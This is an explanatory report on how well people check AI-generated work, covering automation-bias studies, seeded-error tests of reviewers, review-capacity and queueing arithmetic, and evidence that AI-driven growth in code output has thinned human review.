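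Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But a harmful change was possible only when the AI was wrong and the expert had first been right, which rules out many of the 560 estimates. If 150 remained, for example, the experts would have followed the AI's wrong recommendation in about a quarter of them. A purchasing director who reads 7% as the chance that an expert will follow a wrong recommendation would be much too optimistic.

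Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, and an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may give a different answer even without the AI. No group made both rounds of estimates unaided, so the experiment can't separate this ordinary variation from deference.

There were 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without. A test that only counted errors would not have shown this difference. The experts also gave the AI's prediction more weight when they had to hurry.

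### Weaker bias among experts, and good advice that goes to waste

Much of the evidence for strong automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks that did not match their jobs. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

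This comparison is a good reason not to apply figures from online experiments to a company's own specialists, but it is weaker as proof that specialists are safe from the bias. It covers few studies, its breakdown adds up to ten rather than nine, and counting the studies that found a bias ignores how large the bias was. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, most of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. The pathology experiment used experts on a familiar task and still found some harmful changes, though the experts followed the AI across the threshold against their first judgement in only 67 of 560 estimates.

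*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether physicians who had a chatbot's help were copying its assessments. The researchers did barely better than chance at telling these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, which suggests that the physicians were not copying wholesale. But the trial did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so it provides little evidence of what physicians would do with a convincing assessment that was wrong.

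People can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 trial in which 25 American physicians had GPT-4 along with their usual reference materials and another 25 had only the usual materials. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

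Some physicians may have stubbornly rejected correct diagnoses, but others may never have received the better answers, because the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. The trial measured final scores. Without a record of what each physician saw and changed, we can't tell how much of a poor result came from bad prompts and how much from under-reliance.

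The result is now mostly of historical interest. Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed it up in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and workflows designed for collaboration. The clinicians' results with AI did not differ statistically from those of the AI alone, which scored about 90%. That removes most of the waste, but the clinicians still added no measurable accuracy to the AI's own.

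The same people can rely too little on AI and also make less effort themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI appeared confident. A manager who saw only that they often overruled the AI might wrongly assume that they were checking it thoroughly.

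### Whether the AI label changes the check

Reviewers may miss an error because it came from an AI system or because they are bad at finding that kind of error. One way to tell which is to show people the same flawed work under different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

The researchers showed each teacher a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which they randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the exercise's five answers were correct. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

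When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI system. The estimated gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subject and region. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

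The AI label therefore made teachers correct less, but only for one kind of mistake. This effect was also modest compared with how much teachers under-corrected without the label. Those who thought they were checking a colleague's work left nearly half of a three-point error in place.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred because they considered the AI system capable, but this explanation is less certain than the effect. The teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after marking, and on average they rated the human grader as more able. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

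An organisation can run the same test on its own reviewers. If they find 65% of the errors in briefings labelled as AI-generated and 66% in identical briefings labelled as a colleague's work, telling them to distrust AI will not help much. They need more time, better sources or more knowledge of the subject. The experiment also suggests planting errors in both directions, since a team that catches overestimated costs may miss underestimated ones.

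### Running a seeded-error test

Asking reviewers how reliable their system is is no substitute for a test. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues showed doctors an AI system's classification of patients as highly or less sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for patients the AI had classified as highly sensitive. They made the same mistake when the treatment did not work at all.

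For supplier briefings, a seeded-error test could run as follows:

1. Decide what counts as an error. For example, include any wrong fact or missing contract term that could change the decision to renew.
2. Collect mistakes that the AI system has really made, and model the planted ones on them. In *World of ScoreCraft*, an experiment on classifying stages of sleep, researchers made 20% of the recommendations wrong and based them on the mix-ups that specialists most often make. Remove some important facts as well as altering others, or the test will miss omission errors.
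3. Ask an expert outside the review team to confirm that each planted error is wrong and that a reviewer could find it with the usual sources. The trial record on MedPath shows that Qazi and colleagues aimed for errors that were subtle but that trained doctors could identify.
4. Put one error into each of 40 briefings, and distribute these at random among reviewers and over several weeks.
5. Add some briefings that the expert has thoroughly checked and found sound, to measure how often reviewers reject good work.
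6. Keep the usual deadlines, labels and workload. Count an error as found only if the reviewer identifies it, since a reviewer may reject the right briefing for the wrong reason.
7. Correct every planted error before the briefing leaves the review stage.

Planted errors should make up a small share of the work, since reviewers may catch more of them when errors are common. If 40 errors are planted among 400 briefings, one briefing in ten contains an error. Planting them among 2,000 briefings lowers the rate to one in fifty, which is more realistic, but the test takes five times as long if reviewers handle the same number of briefings each week.

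### From the detection rate to the errors that escaped

Suppose the reviewers find 26 of the 40 planted errors, a detection rate of 65%. With only 40 errors, chance affects the result a good deal, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take roughly 90 planted errors, and five points either side would take about 350.

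The reviewers also reject six of the 60 briefings that the expert had found sound. The false rejection rate is 10%, with an interval of about 5% to 20%.

During the same period, the reviewers find 13 real errors that nobody planted. If they find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, those 13 are 65% of the total:

Real errors present = 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20

Errors that escaped = 20 − 13 = 7

This estimate is rough. If the true detection rate is 78%, there were about 17 real errors and four escaped, but if it is 50%, there were 26 and 13 escaped. Chance also affects how many of the real errors the reviewers found, so the uncertainty is wider than this range. Even so, an estimate of probably around seven escaped errors, and possibly more than a dozen, is far more useful to a manager than an approval rate of 95%.

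The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, which is often doubtful. People who plant errors tend to think of simple ones, such as a changed price or a wrong date, while a capable AI system's remaining errors may lie in a poor comparison or a missing condition. If reviewers find only 40% of the real errors, the 13 they found imply a total of about 32, of which they missed 19 or 20.

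Calculating a separate rate for each kind of error reduces this problem. Suppose reviewers found 18 of 20 planted wrong figures and eight of 20 planted omissions. The overall rate is still 65%, but it combines 90% for wrong figures with 40% for omissions. If five of the 13 real errors they found were wrong figures and eight were omissions, the estimated total is 5 ÷ 0.9 plus 8 ÷ 0.4, or about 26 real errors. About 13 therefore escaped, nearly all of them omissions, which is almost twice the number estimated from the overall rate.

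The organisation can also test whether the planted errors were as hard to catch as real ones by having an expert recheck a random sample of approved briefings against the original documents, with no time limit. If the expert finds many more errors than the estimate predicts, the planted errors were too easy. This check takes a lot of expert time, and when errors are rare even a large sample may contain only one or two, but no other part of the exercise measures real errors that the reviewers missed.

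Results for individual reviewers deserve little weight. If four reviewers each receive ten planted errors, one may find eight and another five. The 95% confidence intervals for their detection rates are about 49% to 94% and 24% to 76%, so the difference could easily be luck. Similarly, a team whose detection rate rises from 65% to 75% between two tests of 40 errors may not have improved.

### Planting errors fairly and removing them

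A seeded-error test involves some deception, because it works only if reviewers don't know which errors are planted. Researchers normally need someone else's approval for this. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the advance registration of Qazi and colleagues' trial in the AEA RCT Registry, records that a university ethics board approved the design, which hid the planted errors from the physicians. The patients were fictitious, so a missed error could not hurt anyone.

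A company that tests its staff on live work has neither safeguard unless it creates them. It can tell reviewers in advance that it runs tests, why it does so and who will see the results, without saying when a test will happen. This may make people a little more careful, but secret testing could damage the trust that makes them report their own mistakes. Ten errors per person are too few to rank anyone reliably, so using the results for discipline would be unfair as well as bad for morale. The company should also show reviewers the errors they missed, while they still remember the briefing.

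The greater danger is that a planted error, such as a false price, reaches the purchasing manager and causes the harm the test was meant to measure. The safest method is to plant errors in copies of past briefings that nobody will act on, provided reviewers cannot recognise them. If the test uses live briefings, the organisation should hold each one until someone has restored the correct text, and should exclude urgent briefings and any others where a delay could cause harm.

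Someone outside the review team should keep a list of every planted error, with the original wording, the file and the reviewer who received it. After the test, a second person can compare each corrected file with its original and search for copies in email, shared folders and later drafts. The search should include any document store the AI system draws on, because the system may otherwise cite a planted error in a later briefing.

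## Calculating whether review can keep up with output

Reviewers who find 90% of the errors in the work they check will still miss more than half of all errors if they have time to check only half of the work. They have enough time only if the checking load is no greater than verification capacity:

V × L ≤ C

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito argues that thorough review is possible only while the ratio V × L / C is no more than 1, where V is the number of outputs per period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available per period. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies much the same ratio to academic peer review and calls it "verification pressure". *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which AI agents produce decisions with the rate at which a person can verify them, and argues that approval becomes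 a formality when the first rate is much higher than the second.

Suppose three people in a purchasing department know enough to check supplier briefings, and each can spend ten hours a week on it, so C is 30 hours. If the AI system writes 24 briefings a week and each takes an hour to check, the team has six hours to spare. If it writes 40, the team is ten hours short. The team can then leave ten briefings unchecked each week, spend 45 minutes on each instead of an hour, or let a backlog build up. After six weeks the backlog would be 60 hours, or two weeks of the team's checking time.

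Managers may not be able to tell from the number of reported errors that review has fallen behind output. Suppose 5% of briefings contain an error and a proper check finds 80% of errors. If the department receives 100 briefings in a month and checks them all, it finds four errors and misses one. If it receives 400 but can check only 100, chosen at random, it still finds about four but misses about 16.

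### Estimating the three quantities from logs

V is usually the easiest to find, because document systems and code repositories record each new item. But a count can understate the growth in work if the items are getting longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code. If both figures applied to the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. Review time need not triple, since some long changes are repetitive, but a manager who counted only the changes could miss much of the growth.

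L is harder to estimate because many logs record how long an item stayed open rather than how long anyone worked on it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time reviewers actively spend examining a code change, which is the only time that belongs in L, from the time the change spends in review and the total time from publication to closure.

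The same rule suits rework. Programmers in the study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) were told that if a change waited three days for review and then needed 20 minutes of corrections, they should record 20 minutes.

For documents, a timer may be enough to measure L. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer spent 1,176 minutes deciding which of 1,131 records belonged in a literature review, or 1.04 minutes per record. A team that divided up the screening spent a combined 1.44 minutes per record. L therefore depends on how an organisation arranges the checking as well as on the documents.

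A log shows how long reviewers spent, which may be less than the time the work needed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief with two wrong figures. One checks it against the source documents, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Averaging the two would give an L of 20 minutes, which is too short for the check that found the errors. An overloaded team can appear to have enough capacity because its reviewers have already started to hurry.

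To get a better estimate, an organisation can time some reviews without a deadline, plant errors in the material, and use the times only if the detection rate is acceptable. Naito also suggests using past records to plot each reviewer's daily workload against the errors found later. The organisation would then keep the workload below the level where errors start to rise.

L may also differ between AI-written and human-written work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight code-review activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). Running the code had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones. These rankings show that reviewers divide their time differently, but not that reviews take longer overall. A randomised trial by Maddila and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see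 AI-suggested fixes, because they stopped to check them. The increase disappeared when the software showed the suggestions only to the people who had written the code.

Because C counts only competent reviewers, an organisation has to decide who qualifies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers be able to do the task without AI, and that the organisation regularly test how many planted faults they catch unaided. Suppose the purchasing department asks two new recruits to spend ten hours a week each on checking. Counting their hours would raise C from 30 hours to 50, above the load of 40. But if the recruits can't recognise an outdated tariff, their approval verifies nothing and C is still 30. They could still reduce L by finding the source documents for the experts.

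People competent to review also have other work. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 respondents reported spending a median of about three hours a week on code review. A team of ten programmers may therefore have closer to 30 hours a week for review than 400, unless it gives up other work. If the reviewers also correct errors that review missed, the organisation must either subtract that time from C or add it to the load.

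A department can also have enough review hours in total but too few from people with a particular expertise. If 12 of the 24 weekly briefings each need an hour from someone who understands contract law, and the only such person has eight hours, four of those 12 will go without a proper legal check. The department's six spare hours can't cover them because they belong to people who don't have that expertise.

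### Counting rework as well as review

The condition V × L ≤ C compares averages, so it does not show how long work waits when briefings arrive unevenly or a few of them need long corrections. To calculate these waits, Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model treats the reviewing team as a single server that takes one task at a time. Tasks arrive at random, and the team either does each one manually or checks an AI-written draft.

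For an AI-assisted task, the reviewer spends r hours on the check. An error escapes with probability p and then causes R hours of rework on average, so:

Average human time per AI-assisted task = r + p × R

In their main example, r is half an hour and p is 15%. The average task takes 0.85 hours, which implies that each escaped error causes about two hours and 20 minutes of rework. So 85% of the tasks take half an hour, and the rest take nearly three hours on average. Manual tasks take one hour on average and vary little in length.

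A longer check reduces p, though each extra minute helps less than the one before. A shorter check can therefore increase the total time. If halving the check to 15 minutes doubled the chance of an escaped error to 30%, the average would rise from 0.85 hours to 0.95.

AI saves human time only if this average is below the time the task would take manually, and review alone can use up much of the saving. *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI systems with experienced professionals on realistic work tasks, reports that professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI version. If an expert reviewed each draft from GPT-5, accepted the 39% that graders had preferred to the human version and redid the rest, the work would be only 1.12 times faster.

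This calculation understates the model's usefulness, because graders considered many of the losing drafts usable. But as Lijo points out, review time would limit the gain to about 3.6 times even if the expert accepted every draft. GPT-5 is also well behind current systems. If experts accepted 90% of a newer system's drafts and everything else stayed the same, the gain would be about 2.6 times.

If customers or another department correct the errors, the reviewing team's records will understate the cost of the AI-assisted process. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend linking each piece of rework, the reviewer's time and a note of the error to the task that caused the rework.

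### Why the spread of task times matters

Suppose a reviewer does ten one-hour tasks on Monday without a break. A colleague who arrives with a question at a random moment during those ten hours will wait half an hour on average for the current task to end.

On Tuesday, the reviewer does nine half-hour tasks and one that takes five and a half hours. The average task still takes one hour, but the colleague has a 55% chance of arriving during the long one, and would then wait an average of two and three-quarter hours. Counting arrivals during short tasks as well, the average wait is a little over an hour and a half. Long tasks cause a disproportionate share of the waiting because they take up so much of the day.

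When tasks also wait behind one another, the average wait follows the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory:

W = (ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²) ÷ 2) × (m ÷ C)

- W is the average time a task waits before someone starts it, in hours.
- m is the average human time per task, including any rework.
- C is the team's capacity, now in hours of reviewer attention per hour. The example uses 1.
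- ρ (rho) is utilisation, the share of capacity in use. It equals λ × m ÷ C, where λ (lambda) is the average number of tasks that arrive per hour.
- c² is the squared coefficient of variation, a measure of spread. It equals the variance of the human time per task divided by the square of its average.

Utilisation is the checking load, including rework, divided by capacity. The condition V × L ≤ C allows it to reach 100%, but a team needs some slack because the factor ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) in the formula rises from 1 at 50% utilisation to 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the wait has no limit, because a team that loses an hour when no work is waiting can't recover it on a busier day.

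### The worked example

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, manual tasks average one hour with a c² of 0.10, and AI-assisted tasks average 0.85 hours with a c² of 1.25. At 0.5 tasks an hour, manual work uses 50% of capacity:

Manual wait = 1 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 hours

AI-assisted work uses only 42.5%, but its times are much more spread out:

AI-assisted wait = (0.425 ÷ 0.575) × 1.125 × 0.85 = 0.71 hours

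The average task is shorter, yet the average wait is nearly ten minutes longer. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait instead falls from 4.95 hours to about 3.1, because the manual team is so close to its limit that a 15% saving in time per task matters more than the wider spread of task times.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Manual utilisation | Manual wait | AI-assisted utilisation | AI-assisted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
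| **0.5** | 50% | 0.55 hours | 42.5% | 0.71 hours |
| **0.8** | 80% | 2.2 hours | 68% | 2.0 hours |
| **0.9** | 90% | 4.95 hours | 76.5% | 3.1 hours |
| **1.04** | Over 100% | Never clears | 88.4% | 7.3 hours |
| **1.18** | Over 100% | Never clears | Just over 100% | Never clears |

The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate, tasks wait longer with AI. But with these figures, AI never adds more than about a minute to the total time from arrival to completion, at any rate the manual team can sustain. At 0.5 tasks an hour, for example, the total is 1.55 hours manually and 1.56 hours with AI. The longer wait would matter mainly where a delay before anyone looks at the task is harmful, as with an urgent complaint.

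Growth in volume is a much larger danger. A team that handles 0.8 tasks an hour manually has an average wait of 2.2 hours. If it adopts AI and the volume stays the same, the wait falls slightly. But people tend to produce more drafts when drafting takes less effort. If volume rises by 30%, to 1.04 tasks an hour, the wait rises to about 7.3 hours. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, work arrives faster than the team can finish it and the queue keeps growing, even though each task takes less time than it did manually.

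A much smaller increase uses up the saving. At 0.94 tasks an hour, about 18% more than before, utilisation is back at 80%, but the wait is 3.8 hours instead of the original 2.2 because the spread is wider.

AI can still rescue a team that manual work has overloaded. With 1.1 tasks an hour, a manual team would fall further behind every day. The smallest share of tasks that it must handle with AI is:

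(λ × manual time − C) ÷ (λ × (manual time − AI-assisted time)) = 0.1 ÷ 0.165 = 61%

Above that share the team can keep up. But even if it uses AI for every task, the average wait is nearly 14 hours.

### Applying the queueing model to a real team

Bartolucci and Vivo's figures are illustrative and do not come from an organisation, so a team that wants to use the formula needs its own. The hardest figure to measure is c², because it depends largely on a few very long cases, which a team may miss if it stops measuring after a month. Suppose a team has logged 100 AI-assisted tasks that match the example exactly. If one of the half-hour tasks later causes 20 hours of rework, the average rises from 0.85 hours to 1.05, and c² rises from 1.25 to about 4.3. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the calculated wait rises from 0.71 hours to about 3.1.

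Some public data loosely resemble the pattern of many quick tasks and a few long ones. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Developers merged 28.3% in under a minute, while others led to long exchanges of comments.

But nearly all of the instant merges involved a single agent, Codex, so they may reflect how developers used that product more than they reflect AI-written code in general. A merge within a minute is also unlikely to include a careful review. The researchers measured effort by counting reviews and comments, so their data can't supply a value for c².

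The basic formula also assumes that tasks arrive independently, but contract renewals may cluster at the end of a quarter. A standard approximation for uneven arrivals replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. If that squared coefficient is 3, the AI-assisted wait at 0.9 tasks an hour rises from 3.1 hours to about 5.9.

The model makes several other simplifications that matter. It treats the team as one pool of attention, so it can't show cases where the only lawyer is overloaded while junior staff have time to spare. It assumes that a longer check makes errors less likely to escape but doesn't reduce the severity of those that do. It also keeps the arrival rate fixed, although people may stop asking for briefings if the queue gets too long.

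The formula also assumes that reviewers do not hurry when the queue grows, although the same researchers predict that they will. If they do hurry, a team with a calculated wait of seven hours might have a short queue but more escaped errors. A short queue is therefore not good evidence that V × L is below C.

### How long extra capacity lasts

An organisation that is short of reviewers can hire or train more. Naito calculates how long this helps if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. With constant capacity, the time until the load exceeds it is:

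Years = ln(C ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here g is the annual growth rate of the load, and ln is the natural logarithm. The purchasing department started with a load of 24 hours and a capacity of 30. If the load grows by 30% a year, it will exceed capacity in about ten months.

Doubling capacity to 60 hours adds 2.6 years (ln(2) ÷ ln(1.3)). The extra time is the same whatever the department's starting point, because a load that grows by 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years.

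If the department hired steadily enough to add three hours of weekly capacity every year, it would have about 16 months instead of ten. Slowing the load's growth from 30% a year to 15% would help more, giving the department about 19 months without hiring anyone. Capacity can keep up permanently only if it grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

The arithmetic is correct, but the growth rate is assumed. Naito calls V × L ≤ C an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and does not estimate how fast load grows in any organisation. Load cannot grow by 30% a year forever, and a rate measured while staff are first adopting AI may soon fall.

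The result is also meant for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. A purchasing department commissions its own briefings and can limit their number, whereas a patent office has much less freedom to turn applications away.

L may also fall as AI systems improve. Lijo models a reviewer who knows the system's error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the loss from a missed error. As long as checking remains worthwhile, a tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the optimal checking time by about 2.3 times the average time needed to find an error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a 25-minute check would shrink by about 11.5 minutes to 13.5, and volume could rise by 85% without increasing the load. At 30% growth a year, volume would rise that much in a little over two years.

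Naito is less optimistic, because checking whether statements are correct is only part of the work. A reviewer must also work out whether a passage states a fact, draws an inference or gives an opinion, and someone has to act on the output afterwards. Better accuracy may not shorten either task. But nobody has measured how these parts of L change as AI improves, so an organisation planning its review staff should time its reviews again after each major system change.

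## What happens in organisations when checking falls short

Software teams keep the best records of what happens when there is more AI-written work than people have time to check, because their tools log every proposed code change, who reviewed it, what the reviewer wrote and when the change took effect. For most other work, the evidence comes from surveys and failures that became public.

### A company that doubled its output

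In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

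The share of changes with written comments from reviewers fell from about 39% to 21%, but people were doing more reviewing in total because the volume of changes grew. The table applies these shares to that growth, assuming both cover the same period.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **All changes** | 100 | 310 |
| **A person commented** | 39 | 65 |
| **A person approved without commenting** | 50 | 146 |
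| **No person reviewed the change** | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The 146 approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

A manager who watched only the overall completion time would also have wrongly thought that the review bottleneck had cleared. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took more than about 63 hours to complete. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more and more of them skipped this kind of review.

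Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, changes the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. The decline in review therefore affected AI-written and other code alike, which looks more like a shortage of reviewers' time than automation bias.

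This was a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools. It measured success by the number of completed changes, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of review.

### Evidence from open-source projects

Public software projects show a similar thinning, although researchers disagree about its extent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026.

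Another person still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code on those changes fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. On changes with detectable AI use, they fell to 36% of that rate. The typical regular contributor also submitted 2.8 times as much code. Very roughly, then, people were writing at least as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code.

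Human review was least common for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, each of which had at least 300 changes merged (added to a project's main code) in at least one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Part of this drop reflects a change in the mix of projects, since the rate was about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

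Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written changes. Developers may have trusted agents too readily at first and then learned to treat their changes like human-written ones.

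However, for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

The share of changes that go unreviewed also depends on which projects are counted. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes. But in projects that also had human-written changes for comparison, 29% of agent-written changes and 35% of human-written ones had no recorded review. Many of the unreviewed changes came from projects outside that comparison, which may never have had much review.

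The counts in the same study imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes in the shared projects and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human-written changes. An organisation that counts every human comment as review will overestimate how much checking its AI-written work receives.

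Code changes that people make with AI's help may get less outside attention than changes that agents make alone. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged changes people made with AI's help received no review or comment from anyone else. This may be because a developer's name on a change reassures colleagues, but it may also be because many of these developers had the right to merge their own work.

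The most alarming figures come from Faros, which sells the monitoring platform that supplied the data. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. In the quarters of highest use, median review time was five times as long, incidents per change had more than tripled, and teams merged 31% more changes without review. Faros left out every measure without a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so the report is bound to give an impression of widespread change.

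The 31% is an increase, not the share of changes that went unreviewed. Merged changes per developer rose by about 16% in the same comparison. If the 31% is the rise in the number of unreviewed changes, their share rose by only about 13%, for example from 20% to just under 23%.

### Whether more defects get through

Less checking does no harm if the work is good enough. At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

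Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 public projects for about a year after merging. Developers and agents changed agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but they changed agent-written lines to fix problems at a 46% higher rate. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, corrective work tended to rise the next month, including fixes made by people.

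The two results are compatible because developers reverse a change when it fails badly enough to remove, while tracking lines of code also picks up small repairs made weeks later. An organisation that counts only reversals could miss most of its rework.

Xia and Miller also found that agent-written code needed more maintenance in projects with a higher share of unreviewed merges, about 6% more for every ten percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that skipping review causes problems later, but it is only a correlation. Projects that skip reviews may also write fewer tests or take on harder problems. Some of the extra maintenance may also be corrections that other projects make before merging.

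Averages for "AI code" also hide large differences between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differed more from one another than from human developers. A team will learn more from measuring its own agent than from any of these averages.

### What reviewers say about the work

Outside software, researchers rely mostly on what people tell them. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, the New Zealand academics Tate and Yang describe how people who don't know a subject send AI-generated reports to specialist colleagues for a "sanity check". The sender can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the specialist then spends hours correcting it. Some specialists let errors go because they can't keep up. If specialists resign, the organisation may replace them with junior staff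 who trust AI output more and approve it faster.

Their article grew out of an industry panel discussion for business students. It gives no sample or method, so it illustrates how overload can feel but does not show how common it is.

Tate and Yang also write that a report's author once did about 80% of the work and its reviewer 20%, and that these proportions have now reversed. This could happen even if each report takes no longer to review. Suppose a report used to take 40 hours to write and ten to review. If AI cuts the writing to two hours and the review still takes ten, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 83%. The reviewer has more work only if more reports arrive or each one needs more correction.

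In a larger survey, Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside questioned 1,488 full-time US workers about mental fatigue from AI use (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. A summary by Particle.news adds that people who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little.

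The 14% is hard to interpret because the survey question named AI as the cause of the fatigue and covered any past occurrence. Someone with one bad afternoon and someone exhausted every week would both say yes. The comparison by amount of oversight is more informative, but people who oversee many AI tools may also have more demanding jobs. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

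In a 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. They reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. Because the survey relied on people's own accounts, it could not capture errors they had accepted without noticing.

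### Who bears the cost

The person who generates a document saves time immediately, but someone else often has to check it. *AI Debt* (2026) compares this to borrowing. The principal is the work needed to correct material that someone produced faster than they validated it, and interest accumulates while the material goes uncorrected. Unlike an ordinary borrower, the person who incurs this debt often leaves someone else to repay it.

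Suppose an analyst saves two hours by not checking a report, then sends it to six colleagues who each spend half an hour trying to make sense of a wrong figure. Together they lose three hours, one more than the analyst saved. If one of them copies the figure into a budget, somebody will have to correct that too. The analyst's records will show that the report took less time to write, but not the time other people spent dealing with the error.

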